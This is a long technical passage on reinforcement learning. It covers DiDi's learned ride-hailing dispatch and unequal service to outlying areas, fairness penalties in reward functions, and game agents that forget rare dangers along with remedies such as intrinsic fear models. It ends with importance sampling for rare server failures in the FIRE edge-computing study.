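The Chinese company DiDi began research on learned dispatch in 2017. *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented the first version, and *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Tang and colleagues) later described its development. DiDi originally broadcast each request to all drivers within a set distance, and the first to accept got the trip. It then moved to central matching, in which the system collects the open requests and free drivers every few seconds and pairs them to get the best total score. At first, this score depended only on the distance to the pickup, so the rider's destination didn't affect the match.

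The learned version divides the city into hexagons and the day into periods of a few minutes. A driver's state is the current hexagon and period. From records of past trips, covering a month for example, temporal-difference learning estimates V, the discounted income that a typical driver in that state will earn by the end of the day. The score for giving a request to a driver is

score = fare + γᵗ × V(destination on arrival) − V(driver's present state)

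where t is the time needed for the pickup and the trip. (The full formula also discounts the fare slightly.)

Suppose two riders in the city centre request trips of equal length, each with a fare of 20. One is going to a busy district, where V is 100, and the other to the outskirts, where V is 80. V is 90 in the centre, and the discount factor for either trip is 0.9. The trip to the busy district scores 20 + 90 − 90 = 20, and the trip to the outskirts scores 20 + 72 − 90 = 2. If only one driver is free, the rider going to the outskirts has to wait.

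If a second driver is idle, the system serves both riders, because a score of 2 is better than the zero for leaving a driver unmatched. But if V on the outskirts is 70, the second trip scores −7, and in the matching problem that Qin and colleagues describe, the rider would wait while the driver stays free. The trip would then need a fare of more than 27. It could also become worthwhile if drivers in the centre were often idle, since their expected income would fall. If that lowered V in the centre to 80, the score would rise to 3.

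Trips from the outskirts to the busy district score higher. If V on the outskirts is 80, a driver there who takes a rider to the busy district for the same fare scores 20 + 90 − 80 = 30. But the system considers only drivers within a set distance of the rider, and many drivers on the outskirts will have arrived with a passenger. Turning down trips into an area therefore means fewer cars are available to people who want to leave it.

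A rider's disadvantage also depends on the time of day. DiDi's estimates are higher in the suburbs before the morning rush, when many people there are about to travel to the centre, and higher in the centre before the evening rush.

Qin and colleagues explain that DiDi did not match drivers to riders by fare alone because, when requests outnumber drivers, the system would serve the most expensive trips first and could repeatedly leave short ones unserved. Destination values can create a similar problem for trips to the outskirts, because the score has no term for how long a rider has waited. DiDi can add rules such as priority levels, which could protect these riders, but Qin and colleagues do not say whether it uses them this way.

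This is a capacity trade-off, but missing data can add to it. The first version kept a separate estimate for each hexagon and period, and the published algorithm starts every estimate at zero. If no driver visited a state during the training period, its estimate would stay at zero, and a trip there from the centre would score −70. The system would then avoid the trips that could correct the estimate.

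DiDi's later version uses a neural network, CVNet, that represents each place by overlapping hexagons of several sizes. Its estimate for a place with few trips can therefore draw on data from the surrounding area, and the network can also reuse some of what it learned in other cities. Sharing parameters between busy and quiet periods made the elevators perform worse, but sharing them between places can improve the estimates for rarely visited states when nearby places have similar values.

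### Gains in DiDi's own tests

DiDi compared the two dispatch methods by alternating between them every three hours and reversing the order each day. It could not give half of a city's riders to each method, because both would have been competing for the same drivers. Even with alternation, one method can affect the other's results, since drivers it has positioned well may benefit the other in the next three hours.

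DiDi adopted the first learned version in more than 20 major Chinese cities after it outperformed matching by pickup distance in tests. In tests in several other cities, CVNet raised total driver income, the share of requests that got a driver and the share that ended in a completed trip by 0.5% to 2% over the existing system. Qin and colleagues do not break these results down by area.

A citywide improvement could hide a large loss in a quiet area. Suppose 2% of requests are for trips to the outskirts, and the share of them that get a driver falls from 80% to 50%. That alone lowers the citywide share by 0.6 percentage points. If the share for all other requests rises by 1.2 points, the citywide share still rises by about 0.6.

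### Requests that stop coming

As in the shuttle example, when riders give up, they reduce the recorded demand that a platform uses to plan its service. Suppose 100 people a day in an outlying area would request a ride if a driver could reach them in 5 minutes. Each month, the platform sends drivers there in proportion to the previous month's requests. If the drivers are scattered at random, the distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Halving the number of drivers for a month therefore raises the pickup time from 5 minutes to 7.1.

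Later demand depends on how easily riders give up. If 10 fewer people request a ride for each extra minute of pickup time, daily requests fall to 79 and then recover to 94 and 98 over the next two months. If 30 fewer do, requests fall to 38, then 6, then zero. The platform's log eventually shows no demand in the area, although the same 100 people would still want a ride if the pickup took 5 minutes.

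An agent trained on this log would give the area a low value, and its estimate would be accurate for the existing service. A single driver sent there as an experiment would find few or no requests. The platform would discover the missing demand only if it provided good service long enough for people to start requesting rides again.

Drivers' choices can make the shortage worse. Ghili and Kumar (2021), in *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness*, model drivers who choose where to work. Drivers wait longer for a request in areas with many other drivers, which encourages them to spread out in line with demand. But they have to travel further to each pickup in areas with few, which encourages them to cluster. As a result, quiet areas get fewer rides even relative to their potential demand, and the imbalance is greater on smaller platforms.

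In this model, a driver who avoids a quiet area also makes it less attractive to other drivers, because pickups there become longer. The driver has no reason to consider this effect, but the platform does. DiDi's score is based on a typical driver's income, so it does not directly count how a driver's arrival on the outskirts benefits others. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that adding up drivers' values only approximates the value of the whole system.

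### What trip records show

A platform's trip counts alone do not show whether an area has few rides because few people want them or because few drivers go there. To distinguish these causes, Ghili and Kumar compare trips into an area with trips out of it. People who travel somewhere usually travel back soon afterwards, so the two numbers should be similar. If a platform carries many more people into an area than out of it, some of them are probably leaving by other means because the platform's service there is slow or expensive. Ghili and Kumar illustrate this with Lyft trips to and from Staten Island, an outlying part of New York City.

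They applied the method to Uber, Lyft and Via trips in New York from July 2017 to December 2019. Areas with fewer arrivals per square mile had fewer departures per arrival, and the gap between busy and quiet areas was wider for smaller platforms. Both patterns remained after they controlled for borough and type of area. They estimated that a platform would need 3.29 to 3.64 million rides a month to avoid this imbalance in New York, about as many as Lyft reached in mid-2018. In separate data from Ride Austin, a non-profit platform in Texas, pickup times strongly affected where drivers chose to work.

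This is good evidence that supply favours busy areas, but it doesn't show that a dispatch algorithm is responsible. In Ghili and Kumar's model, drivers' free choices create more imbalance than the platform wants, and the platform uses prices and wages to reduce it. The platform's optimisation in this model therefore improves service in quiet areas, though it doesn't remove the whole difference.

Streetsblog SF's *Myth Buster: Uber and Lyft Aren't Addressing Transit Deserts* (2020) reports on a study of Chicago by Jesus Barajas and Anne Brown. They found fewer ride-hailing trips in communities that rely more on buses than on trains, after controlling for income, dependence on public transport, and the density of residents and jobs. These are trip counts, so the difference could be due to low demand, poor supply or both.

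Evidence from Los Angeles County is more favourable. Transfers Magazine's *The Equalizer* reports that between September and November 2016, Lyft served neighbourhoods home to 99.8% of the county's residents. This figure does not measure how long people in each area waited.

Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *HCRide*, mapped average waits in 491 regions of Shenzhen during the morning rush, the evening rush and the middle of the day. Waits differed widely between regions, for instance between the central business district and the suburbs, and also varied considerably within the same region. Their data contain 1.07 million orders that drivers served between March and June 2021, so they would not include riders who gave up before getting a car. These studies make it plausible that slow service suppresses requests in quiet areas, but none of them follows riders over time to see whether they stop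 requesting rides.

### Fairness terms in the reward

One way to protect quiet areas is to subtract a penalty for unequal service from the reward. Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, tested this for shared rides, with up to four passengers in a car. They divided New York into 10 neighbourhoods and had the agent maximise

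total income − λ × variance of the share of requests served in each neighbourhood

The variance gives every neighbourhood equal weight, whatever its demand. Serving one more request raises the share served by 10 percentage points in a neighbourhood with 10 requests, but by only 0.1 points in one with 1,000. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to serve places with little demand. The objective still needs the income term, because the variance would also be zero if the agent served nobody.

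Raman and colleagues compared the neighbourhood penalty with three other objectives: the number of requests served, total income, and total income minus a penalty for variance in drivers' incomes. With 50 drivers, penalising variance in drivers' incomes led to the highest share of requests served, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. With 200 drivers, maximising the number of requests served did best on both measures. The neighbourhood penalty did not come first in either case, although it directly targets unequal service.

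The likely reason, according to Raman and colleagues, is that a penalty on unequal incomes encourages drivers to take shorter, cheaper trips, which leaves them time to serve more riders. With 200 drivers, there were not enough short trips for this to work. The fairness penalties also generally reduced incomes, and no objective gave the lowest-earning driver more than the request-count objective did.

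These results come from a simulation of one day, 4 April 2016, based on New York taxi records. The records contain only trips that took place, so the simulated demand leaves out people who could not find a taxi. The neighbourhood penalty would have the same weakness in a real service. If drivers serve 20 of 100 requests, the share served is 20%. If 60 of the unserved riders stop requesting rides, the share rises to 50%, even though drivers still serve only 20 requests.

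*Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (Kang, Chan and colleagues, 2024) also uses a variance penalty, but to equalise drivers' earnings over a week rather than riders' waits. A small neural network uses a month of past requests to predict the number of trips between each pair of locations over the next seven days. The dispatch agent can then let a driver's earnings fall behind temporarily if later requests are likely to make up the difference. Kang and colleagues tested the method on peak-hour taxi trips within Manhattan from March and April 2016, so the data do not cover New York's outer areas.

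The forecasts made drivers' weekly earnings more equal; without them, the variance was 80% higher. However, the fairness penalty cut total earnings by 96%. Kang and colleagues measure a driver's earnings as the distance travelled with passengers minus the distance driven to pick them up. The total was 2,194,901 without the penalty and 95,824 with it. These figures imply an average of about 110,000 per driver without the penalty and 4,800 with it. The highest-earning driver under the penalty earned 5,932, which is less than a driver two standard deviations below the average would have earned without it.

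The choice of penalty helps explain this. If every driver's earnings double, the total doubles but the variance quadruples, so the penalty can outweigh the total when earnings are high. Kang and colleagues multiply the variance by 0.6 to keep the two in balance, but this correction is far too weak at this scale. A simpler method with the same aim did even worse. Its drivers' earnings were all within 150 units of one another but averaged about −76,000, because the drivers travelled further to pickups than they carried passengers.

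Raman and colleagues also propose sharing income among drivers afterwards, without changing the matching. Each driver keeps a fixed fraction of their fares, and the rest goes to drivers who earned less than their estimated contribution to the total. This can narrow differences in pay without reducing total income. It could compensate a driver whose last trip ended on the outskirts, but it does not directly change which riders get a car.

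### Equal waits or locally fair waits

Jiang and colleagues' system, HCRide, compares riders' waits with a benchmark for each region and hour. The benchmark is proportional to the number of passengers per driver. If it is 4 minutes in a region with 100 passengers and 50 drivers, it is 20 minutes in a region with 10 passengers and one driver, because the second region has five times as many passengers per driver. The agent loses reward for each rider's wait and for squared differences between actual waits and the local benchmark.

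HCRide is a constrained MDP, like some ambulance models, but its constraint protects drivers by limiting how often the system sends them to areas far from where they usually work. In Shenzhen, with the limit set at 15% of orders, about 14.7% of orders sent drivers to such areas, compared with 18.2% under a simple rule that minimises immediate waits. The limit could worsen service to the outskirts if few drivers normally work there.

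Jiang and colleagues replayed the Shenzhen orders with 1,200 vehicles. They also replayed 214,000 New York orders from January and February 2024 with 800 vehicles. The table compares HCRide with two versions of the same system that define fairness differently. All figures are reductions compared with the simple rule.

| Definition of fairness | Mean wait, Shenzhen | Unfairness between regions, Shenzhen | Mean wait, New York | Unfairness between regions, New York |
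|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal waits everywhere | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| Best result for the worst-off | 5.4% | 10.0% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Waits judged by local conditions | 5.5% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 15.1% |

The local definition did not measurably lengthen waits compared with the other two, as the differences in mean wait are well within the reported variation. But all three versions include a fairness term, and Jiang and colleagues do not report a version without one, so it is unknown how pursuing fairness at all affects the mean wait. Their measure of unfairness is based on the variance of waits, but they do not make clear whether it compares waits with one another or with HCRide's benchmarks. If it uses the benchmarks, HCRide has an advantage because it was trained to meet them.

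The case for equal waits is that a minute matters as much to someone on the outskirts as to someone in the centre. An equal standard also prevents a platform from using its own shortage of drivers to justify long waits. Under HCRide's formula, the benchmark wait gets longer if drivers leave an area faster than riders do, so service that was once unacceptable may count as fair.

The case for local standards is that a dispatcher can only assign available drivers. To provide a 4-minute wait in a very quiet area, the platform may have to keep a driver idle there while many people wait elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues also report that passengers care particularly about how their wait compares with those of others nearby at about the same time, and a local standard takes this comparison into account.

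A local benchmark is reasonable for judging dispatch over the next few minutes, when the supply of drivers is largely fixed. Over months, the platform can change that supply, so an equal standard or a maximum wait is a better test of whether it is neglecting an area. Ghili and Kumar recommend bonuses for drivers who work in outer areas with long pickups. They argue that the platform should pay part of the cost itself, because each driver who comes to an area shortens pickup times and helps attract others.

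## Game-playing agents that forget dangerous states

When a game-playing agent neglects a rare danger, the cause is usually how it learned. A video game has no queue of people to serve, so the agent can respond well to the danger without delaying anyone. Many game-playing agents use one neural network to estimate the value of every state, and they train it on situations they have met themselves. An agent that learns to avoid a danger stops meeting it, and further training can then erase what the network had learned about it.

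### How frequent states dominate the fit

A network's estimates depend on its parameters, a set of adjustable numbers written together as θ. Training adjusts them to reduce the average squared error over the examples in the data:

error(θ) = Σₛ μ(s) · (V(s; θ) − V(s))²

Here V(s; θ) is the network's estimate for state s, V(s) is the correct value, and μ(s) is the share of examples that come from s. Suppose an agent spends 99% of its time in one state and 1% in another, with true expected costs of 0 and 10. If the network is so small that it must give both states the same estimate θ, the error is

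0.99 × θ² + 0.01 × (θ − 10)²

This is lowest at θ = 0.1, which is almost right for the common state and 9.9 too low for the rare one. If the agent could stop before the rare state at a cost of 1, it would carry on, because it estimates the cost of continuing at only 0.1. The best estimate is 10 times the rare state's share of the data, so the agent would stop only if that share were above 10%.

If each state had its own parameter, both errors could be zero however often each state was visited, in line with Bellman's result for exact solutions. Real networks have many parameters, but changing one alters the estimates for many states. Updates for common states can therefore shift the estimate for a rare state, and few updates correct it.

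### What leaves the replay buffer

A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, uses a large neural network for Q-learning, the elevator agents' method. In games it estimates future reward instead of cost. The agent stores each step (the state, action, reward and next state) in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, new steps replace the oldest ones. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that uniform sampling replays experiences in proportion to how often they occurred, so μ(s) reflects how often the agent recently visited s.

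Suppose an agent's replay buffer holds its most recent million steps, and the agent spends 1% of its first million near a cliff before learning to stay away. After another million steps, the buffer contains no examples of the cliff. If the buffer kept every step instead, the 10,000 early examples would still shrink to 0.01% of the data after 100 million steps.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) describes how an agent can forget a danger it has learned to avoid. Once the agent avoids the catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the training data, and the agent's estimates for states near the danger drift until it goes back. A table of values would not have this problem, because the entry for an unvisited state does not change.

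A larger penalty for the catastrophe helps only while some examples of it remain. In the two-state example, raising the rare state's cost from 10 to 1,000 offsets a fall in its share from 1% to 0.01%, so the estimate is still 0.1.

### A hill, a pole and three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to produce this failure. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each step moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise. The reward for each step equals the player's position, so it increases as the player climbs to the right. The game ends if the player falls off either end.

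A good policy climbs towards the right edge and turns back just before reaching it. A player who starts in the middle and always moves right collects about 37 points in 50 steps and then falls, while one who hovers around 0.9 collects as much every 41 steps for as long as the game lasts. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with continued training it ended up moving right in every state. Reward increases with height all the way up the hill, so a network with no recent examples of falls may extend the trend past the edge.

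In Cart-Pole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The agent fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled at a constant rate of failures per step.

Lipton and colleagues also used three Atari games and counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Seaquest the player shoots fish and must surface for oxygen, in Asteroids the player shoots rocks and avoids collisions, and in Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road.

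### A separate model of danger

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that learns only to recognise danger:

1. After a catastrophe, the agent puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is the *fear radius*. Earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer.
2. The agent trains the second network, the fear model F, on samples drawn half from the danger buffer and half from the safe one. The model learns to output 1 for danger and 0 for safety.
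3. When the agent trains its Q-network, it subtracts a penalty from the value that the network should learn:

target = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. The agent raises λ gradually from zero. Catastrophes are infrequent enough that the agent can store every danger state. Half of the fear model's training data therefore still comes from danger states long after the last catastrophe, and the penalty still affects the Q-network's training even when the Q-network's own buffer contains no falls.

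In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a shorter radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. In more successful runs, it often gave intermediate values of 0.1 to 0.5, which may have helped the agent correct its course earlier.

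The Atari results are weaker evidence about forgetting. With a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, the agents scored higher than plain DQNs in all three games, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often. In Freeway, the plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, so it had no successful policy to forget, and the fear model probably helped by speeding up early learning. Asteroids was the only game in which the agents both scored higher and lost fewer lives.

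### What the penalty can cost

Adding a fear penalty changes the objective, so it could make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss in average reward. J(π) is the average reward of policy π, π\* is the best policy under the original rewards, and π_F is the best policy with the fear penalty. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model outputs 1 in the danger zone and 0 elsewhere, and that π\* spends at most a share ε of its time in that zone.

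The penalty then lowers the average for π\* by at most λ × ε. Since π_F is the best policy with the penalty, its penalised average is at least J(π\*) − λ × ε. Its real average can't be lower than that, because the penalty only ever subtracts. Therefore

J(π_F) ≥ J(π\*) − λ · ε

With a fear factor of 0.5 and a best policy that enters the danger zone in one step in 1,000, the loss is at most 0.0005 per step. If the best policy never enters the zone, there is no loss. Protecting against a danger rare enough to be forgotten therefore sacrifices little reward. By the same argument, π_F spends no more time in the danger zone than π\* does, since otherwise π\* would have the higher penalised average.

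The proof concerns exactly optimal policies, which would handle the danger correctly without a fear model. It shows that the penalty does little harm, but experiments are needed to show that the penalty keeps a real network out of danger.

The guarantee also requires the best policy to stay away from danger. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave, but causes an injury if it shaves slightly closer than the best shave. If the best policy spent 20% of its time in the danger zone and the fear factor were 40, the bound would allow a loss of 8 per step, more than the whole range of rewards. False alarms also loosen the bound, because if the fear model gives positive outputs outside the danger zone, ε becomes its average output along the path of the best policy.

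Above all, somebody must be able to label catastrophes, at least after they happen. A lost life in a game is unambiguous, but an agent cannot fill a danger buffer with harms that its designer doesn't recognise. The fear model also needs labelled examples. Lipton and colleagues show that the expected loss from the model's errors shrinks as the number of labelled states grows, but the agent obtains danger states only by having catastrophes.

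Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) object in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* that this could destroy a robot. They instead give the agent a few image sequences of dangerous behaviour and penalise it when its recent observations resemble them. In a simulated street where death gives no feedback, the agent learned to avoid the danger. Events that appear in neither the agent's data nor anyone else's need a different remedy.

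### Prioritised replay and rare outcomes

A simpler idea is to replay catastrophes more often when training the ordinary Q-network. Lipton and colleagues found that this did no better than the plain DQN, so they suggested that the agent also needs the wider danger zone.

*Prioritised experience replay* chooses examples automatically. It favours those with a large *temporal-difference error* δ, the gap between the network's estimate and its current target. The probability of replaying example i is

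P(i) = |δᵢ|^α / Σⱼ |δⱼ|^α

where α = 0 gives uniform sampling and a larger α favours large errors more strongly. This can help with a rare state that the network has not yet learned. It offers less protection against forgetting, since it can't select an example that has left the buffer. Stored priorities can also be out of date, because the agent recalculates one only when it replays that example. If the network once predicted a danger well, the example has a low priority, which stays low even if later updates spoil the prediction.

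Random outcomes cause a further problem. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, tested a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 2 and a risky one that gives 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The risky action's average reward is only 1, but the rare reward of 100 produces a large error, so prioritised replay replays that outcome too often. At α = 0.6, the setting they used, the estimate for the risky action would settle at about 5.4 without correction, and the agent would prefer it.

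The usual correction gives frequently replayed examples less weight in each update. In these experiments, the correction increased towards full strength during training. Every agent eventually chose the safe action, though those using prioritised replay took longer to do so.

The distortion can last longer. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also used FrozenLake, a grid where the agent occasionally slips, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −300 for falling into a hole. Late in training, agents with uniform replay reached the goal in 86% of test episodes, compared with 62% for agents with prioritised replay. Better tuning could narrow some of the gaps in their experiments.

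Their remedy uses priority to choose which state and action to replay, then picks uniformly among the outcomes recorded for that pair. The agent can therefore replay a rare state more often, which doesn't change the state's correct value, without favouring rare outcomes of the same action, which would change the average that the network learns. This method raised success in FrozenLake to 87%.

Training on balanced samples also makes the fear model overestimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that one in 1,000 recorded states is a danger state, and that a particular state leads to a catastrophe 1% of the time. Drawing half of the examples from the danger buffer multiplies the odds of a danger label by 999, so a perfectly fitted fear model would output 0.91 for that state. This may be acceptable in a warning signal, but the designer has to account for it when choosing λ.

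### Forgetting in newer agents

Forgetting also occurs when the buffer still holds the relevant examples. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, stopped improving at about 6,600 points even though its buffer contained experience from beyond that point. A copy of the agent that started every episode from that point and updated a separate network reached as many as 14,500.

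Across the Atari games, the same procedure improved the median score by 25% for Rainbow, an agent that uses prioritised replay. Doubling the training time improved it by 3.3%, and doubling the size of the network improved it by 7.4%. Fedus and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between parts of a game. The copy also trained only on later states, so some of its advantage may have come from more training on them.

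Agents that start with good skills can lose them in the same way. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) continued training a network that already scored about 5,000 points in NetHack, a dungeon game. The agent rarely left the first level, and its play on later levels got worse while it practised on the first. Adding a penalty for departing from the original network's choices raised the score to over 10,000. In a robot task whose later stages the agent already knew, the best method replayed stored states from those stages. With this method, the agent completed all four stages in 80% of attempts, far more often than with ordinary training.

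The problem persists in current methods. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in spaces at four different angles, with 500,000 steps on each angle before moving to the next. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost its skill at the first angle soon after the switch to the second. So did Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned simulation.

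A third method, SAC, has a replay buffer of a million steps and kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. By then new data had replaced half of the examples from the first task. The remaining half still made up a quarter of the buffer, so forgetting can begin well before the old examples are gone.

When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, all three methods did about as well as when they trained on each task alone, so the networks were large enough to learn all four. A popular remedy that limits changes to important parameters helped PPO only a little. By the end of training, success on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without the remedy and 76 with its best settings. In this experiment the researchers changed the task, whereas Lipton and colleagues' agents changed their own data by learning to avoid danger.

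Recent safety methods use ideas close to the fear model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a network to predict whether a four-legged robot will fall within a set number of steps. The method keeps safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and samples from them in a fixed ratio, because falls become rarer as the robot improves and the predictor could otherwise forget them. It then adjusts unsafe actions directly instead of only penalising them. In simulation, it reduced catastrophic failures under disturbances. As with the fear radius, choosing how far ahead to look involves a trade-off. A longer horizon catches more delayed falls but is harder to learn and can make the robot too cautious.

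*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also stores unsafe states and adds a cost whenever the agent's current state resembles one of them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a safety model trained only on a cautious policy's data rarely learns about the actions that the policy avoids, even though it will later have to judge those actions.

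However, keeping all old data is not a good general solution. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (Kang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that uniform replay uses early examples far more often than later ones, because they have been available for longer. After a million steps, an example from step 1,000 has been replayed about ten times as often as one from step 500,000. The network can overfit to this early experience and adapt poorly to newer data. In the paper's tests, gradually reducing the weight of old examples worked better than prioritised replay. The method keeps a minimum weight because performance can suffer if old examples almost disappear.

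Some forgetting may be useful. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting by training a network on its own predictions, which contain no new information, and recording how much its predictions changed. They found forgetting in every deep-learning setting they tested, including a DQN on Cart-Pole. Moderate forgetting often accompanied faster learning.

A network can also suffer *loss of plasticity*, a reduced ability to learn from new data. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, find that in PPO the amount of plasticity lost depends significantly on how widely the agent varies its actions. An affected agent might be slow to relearn a danger even after meeting it again. To help an agent adapt while still remembering dangers, a designer can use separate buffers, discarding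 old ordinary experience but keeping the few examples of catastrophe.

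## Server failures too rare to learn from ordinary experience

An agent that manages computer services may never see enough failures to learn about them, unlike a game-playing agent that forgets a danger it once knew how to avoid. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *edge computing*, where small servers at phone masts and Wi-Fi access points run nearby users' programs, such as obstacle detection for a moving car.

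In each time slot, the agent chooses which server will run the user's service next and where to keep a backup copy, if anywhere. It must choose before it knows where the user will go. The cost includes the delay between user and server, the expense of moving the service and of storing and moving the backup, and a large penalty if the server fails with no backup elsewhere. Servers fail at random, whatever the agent does.

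### Why ordinary Q-learning underprepares

In one of FIRE's experiments, a failure occurs in 1 slot in 100 and costs 4,000 without a backup. Going without a backup therefore adds an average of 40 per slot. If a backup costs 15 per slot (a figure chosen for illustration), an agent that minimises expected cost exactly will always keep one.

A Q-learning agent has to discover this by trial and error. Suppose each update closes 5% of the gap between the agent's estimate and the latest cost, as in the same experiment, and ignore all other costs. Even if the agent starts with the correct estimate of 40, each slot with neither a backup nor a failure lowers the estimate by 5%. After 20 such slots, the estimate is below 15 and the agent stops using backups. The chance of 20 slots in a row without a failure is 82%.

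Q-learning with a table of values can learn from failures at their natural rate. Its estimates converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate. Siew and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an agent trained at the natural failure rate cannot converge to the best policy, but convergence can take a very long time. With nine access points, FIRE's problem has 360 states and 90 actions, or 32,400 combinations. If the agent tried them all equally often, it would need an average of 3.24 million slots to see one failure per combination.

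Many failures are much rarer than 1 in 100. If an event has probability p per episode, the chance that it never occurs in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 10,000, an agent therefore needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

Measuring the frequency takes far longer. The number of occurrences in n episodes averages n × p and has a standard deviation of about √(n × p), so

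relative standard error ≈ 1/√(n × p)

The estimate's relative standard error is 10% after 100 occurrences, which take about a million episodes. For a 95% chance that the estimate is within 10% of the truth, the agent needs about 3.8 million episodes.

For the same reason, testing a finished policy takes a lot of experience. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, cite an estimate that it could take hundreds of billions of miles of driving to demonstrate that self-driving cars are safe.

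### Importance sampling, step by step

FIRE trains its agent in a simulator that produces extra failures, then corrects for them. The correction is called *importance sampling*. If p is the true probability of a failure and q the simulated one, each slot works as follows:

1. The simulator makes the server fail with probability q and leaves everything else unchanged.
2. The agent observes the cost c and the next state s′.
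3. It calculates a weight w, which is p/q after a failure and (1 − p)/(1 − q) otherwise.
4. It multiplies the new evidence by w and updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ w · (c + γ · minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, the share of the gap that each update closes. Since the simulator produces failures q/p times as often as they really occur and the weight multiplies them by p/q, their contribution to the average is unchanged.

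Take p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, which is FIRE's initial setting. The weights are then 0.02 after a failure and 1.98 otherwise. Suppose that without a backup, a slot costs 4,000 if the server fails and 10 if it does not, and that later costs are zero. The true expected cost is 0.01 × 4,000 + 0.99 × 10 = 49.9. If the current estimate is 30 and α is 0.05, the two possible updates are:

- After a failure, the weighted cost is 0.02 × 4,000 = 80, and the estimate rises to 30 + 0.05 × (80 − 30) = 32.5.
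- After a slot without a failure, the weighted cost is 1.98 × 10 = 19.8, and the estimate falls to 30 + 0.05 × (19.8 − 30) = 29.49.

Each happens half the time, so the weighted costs average 49.9, as they should. Ordinary Q-learning has the same average, but a failure would raise its estimate from 30 to 228.5. Importance sampling reduces the standard deviation of the costs in the updates from 397 to 30, so averaging them to the same precision takes about 170 times fewer slots.

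FIRE adjusts q during training to match the share of expected cost that comes from failures. In this example that share is 40/49.9, or about 80%. When q equals that share, both weighted costs are 49.9 and the noise disappears. The share isn't known in advance, so FIRE estimates it as the agent learns. It also keeps q away from 0 and 1, where some weights would become very large.

Without the correction, the agent would plan as if servers failed half the time. It would pay 15 for a backup whenever a failure costs more than 30, although the true break-even point is 1,500. These weights have the opposite purpose to the extra weight on riders at the shuttle's quiet stop. They remove the extra influence that frequent sampling gives to failures, so the objective stays the same.

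In a model as simple as FIRE's, a simulator could calculate the outcome of each slot both with and without a failure, then average the two, weighted by their true probabilities, instead of sampling failures. Importance sampling is more useful when there are too many possible events to calculate every outcome.

### From evaluating a policy to choosing one

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) developed the method that FIRE extends. Its examples of rare events include a broken network link, a gust of wind that rolls a robot over and sudden turmoil in a financial market. An earlier method required the designer to know every transition probability and be able to change them all. With the 2008 method, the designer needs to know only the rare event's probability and be able to change it in the simulator.

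They define a rare event by both its frequency and its effect on expected cost, so an event that hardly changes expected cost doesn't count, however seldom it happens. Their algorithm estimates the value of a fixed policy, and they prove that its estimates converge. In tests on randomly generated MDPs and a large network-planning task, it did well compared with ordinary temporal-difference learning.

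Siew and colleagues adapted the method to Q-learning, where the policy changes during training. They proved that the version with a table of values converges to the best policy, and built a neural-network version for larger problems.

### FIRE's experiments

Siew and colleagues trained four kinds of agent and then tested them with failures at the true rate of 1 slot in 100.

| Agent | Failures during training | Can it place backups? |
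|---|---|---|
| FIRE | Extra failures, with correction | Yes |
| Ordinary Q-learning | At the true rate | Yes |
| Q-learning without backups | At the true rate | No |
| Q-learning without failures or backups | None | No |

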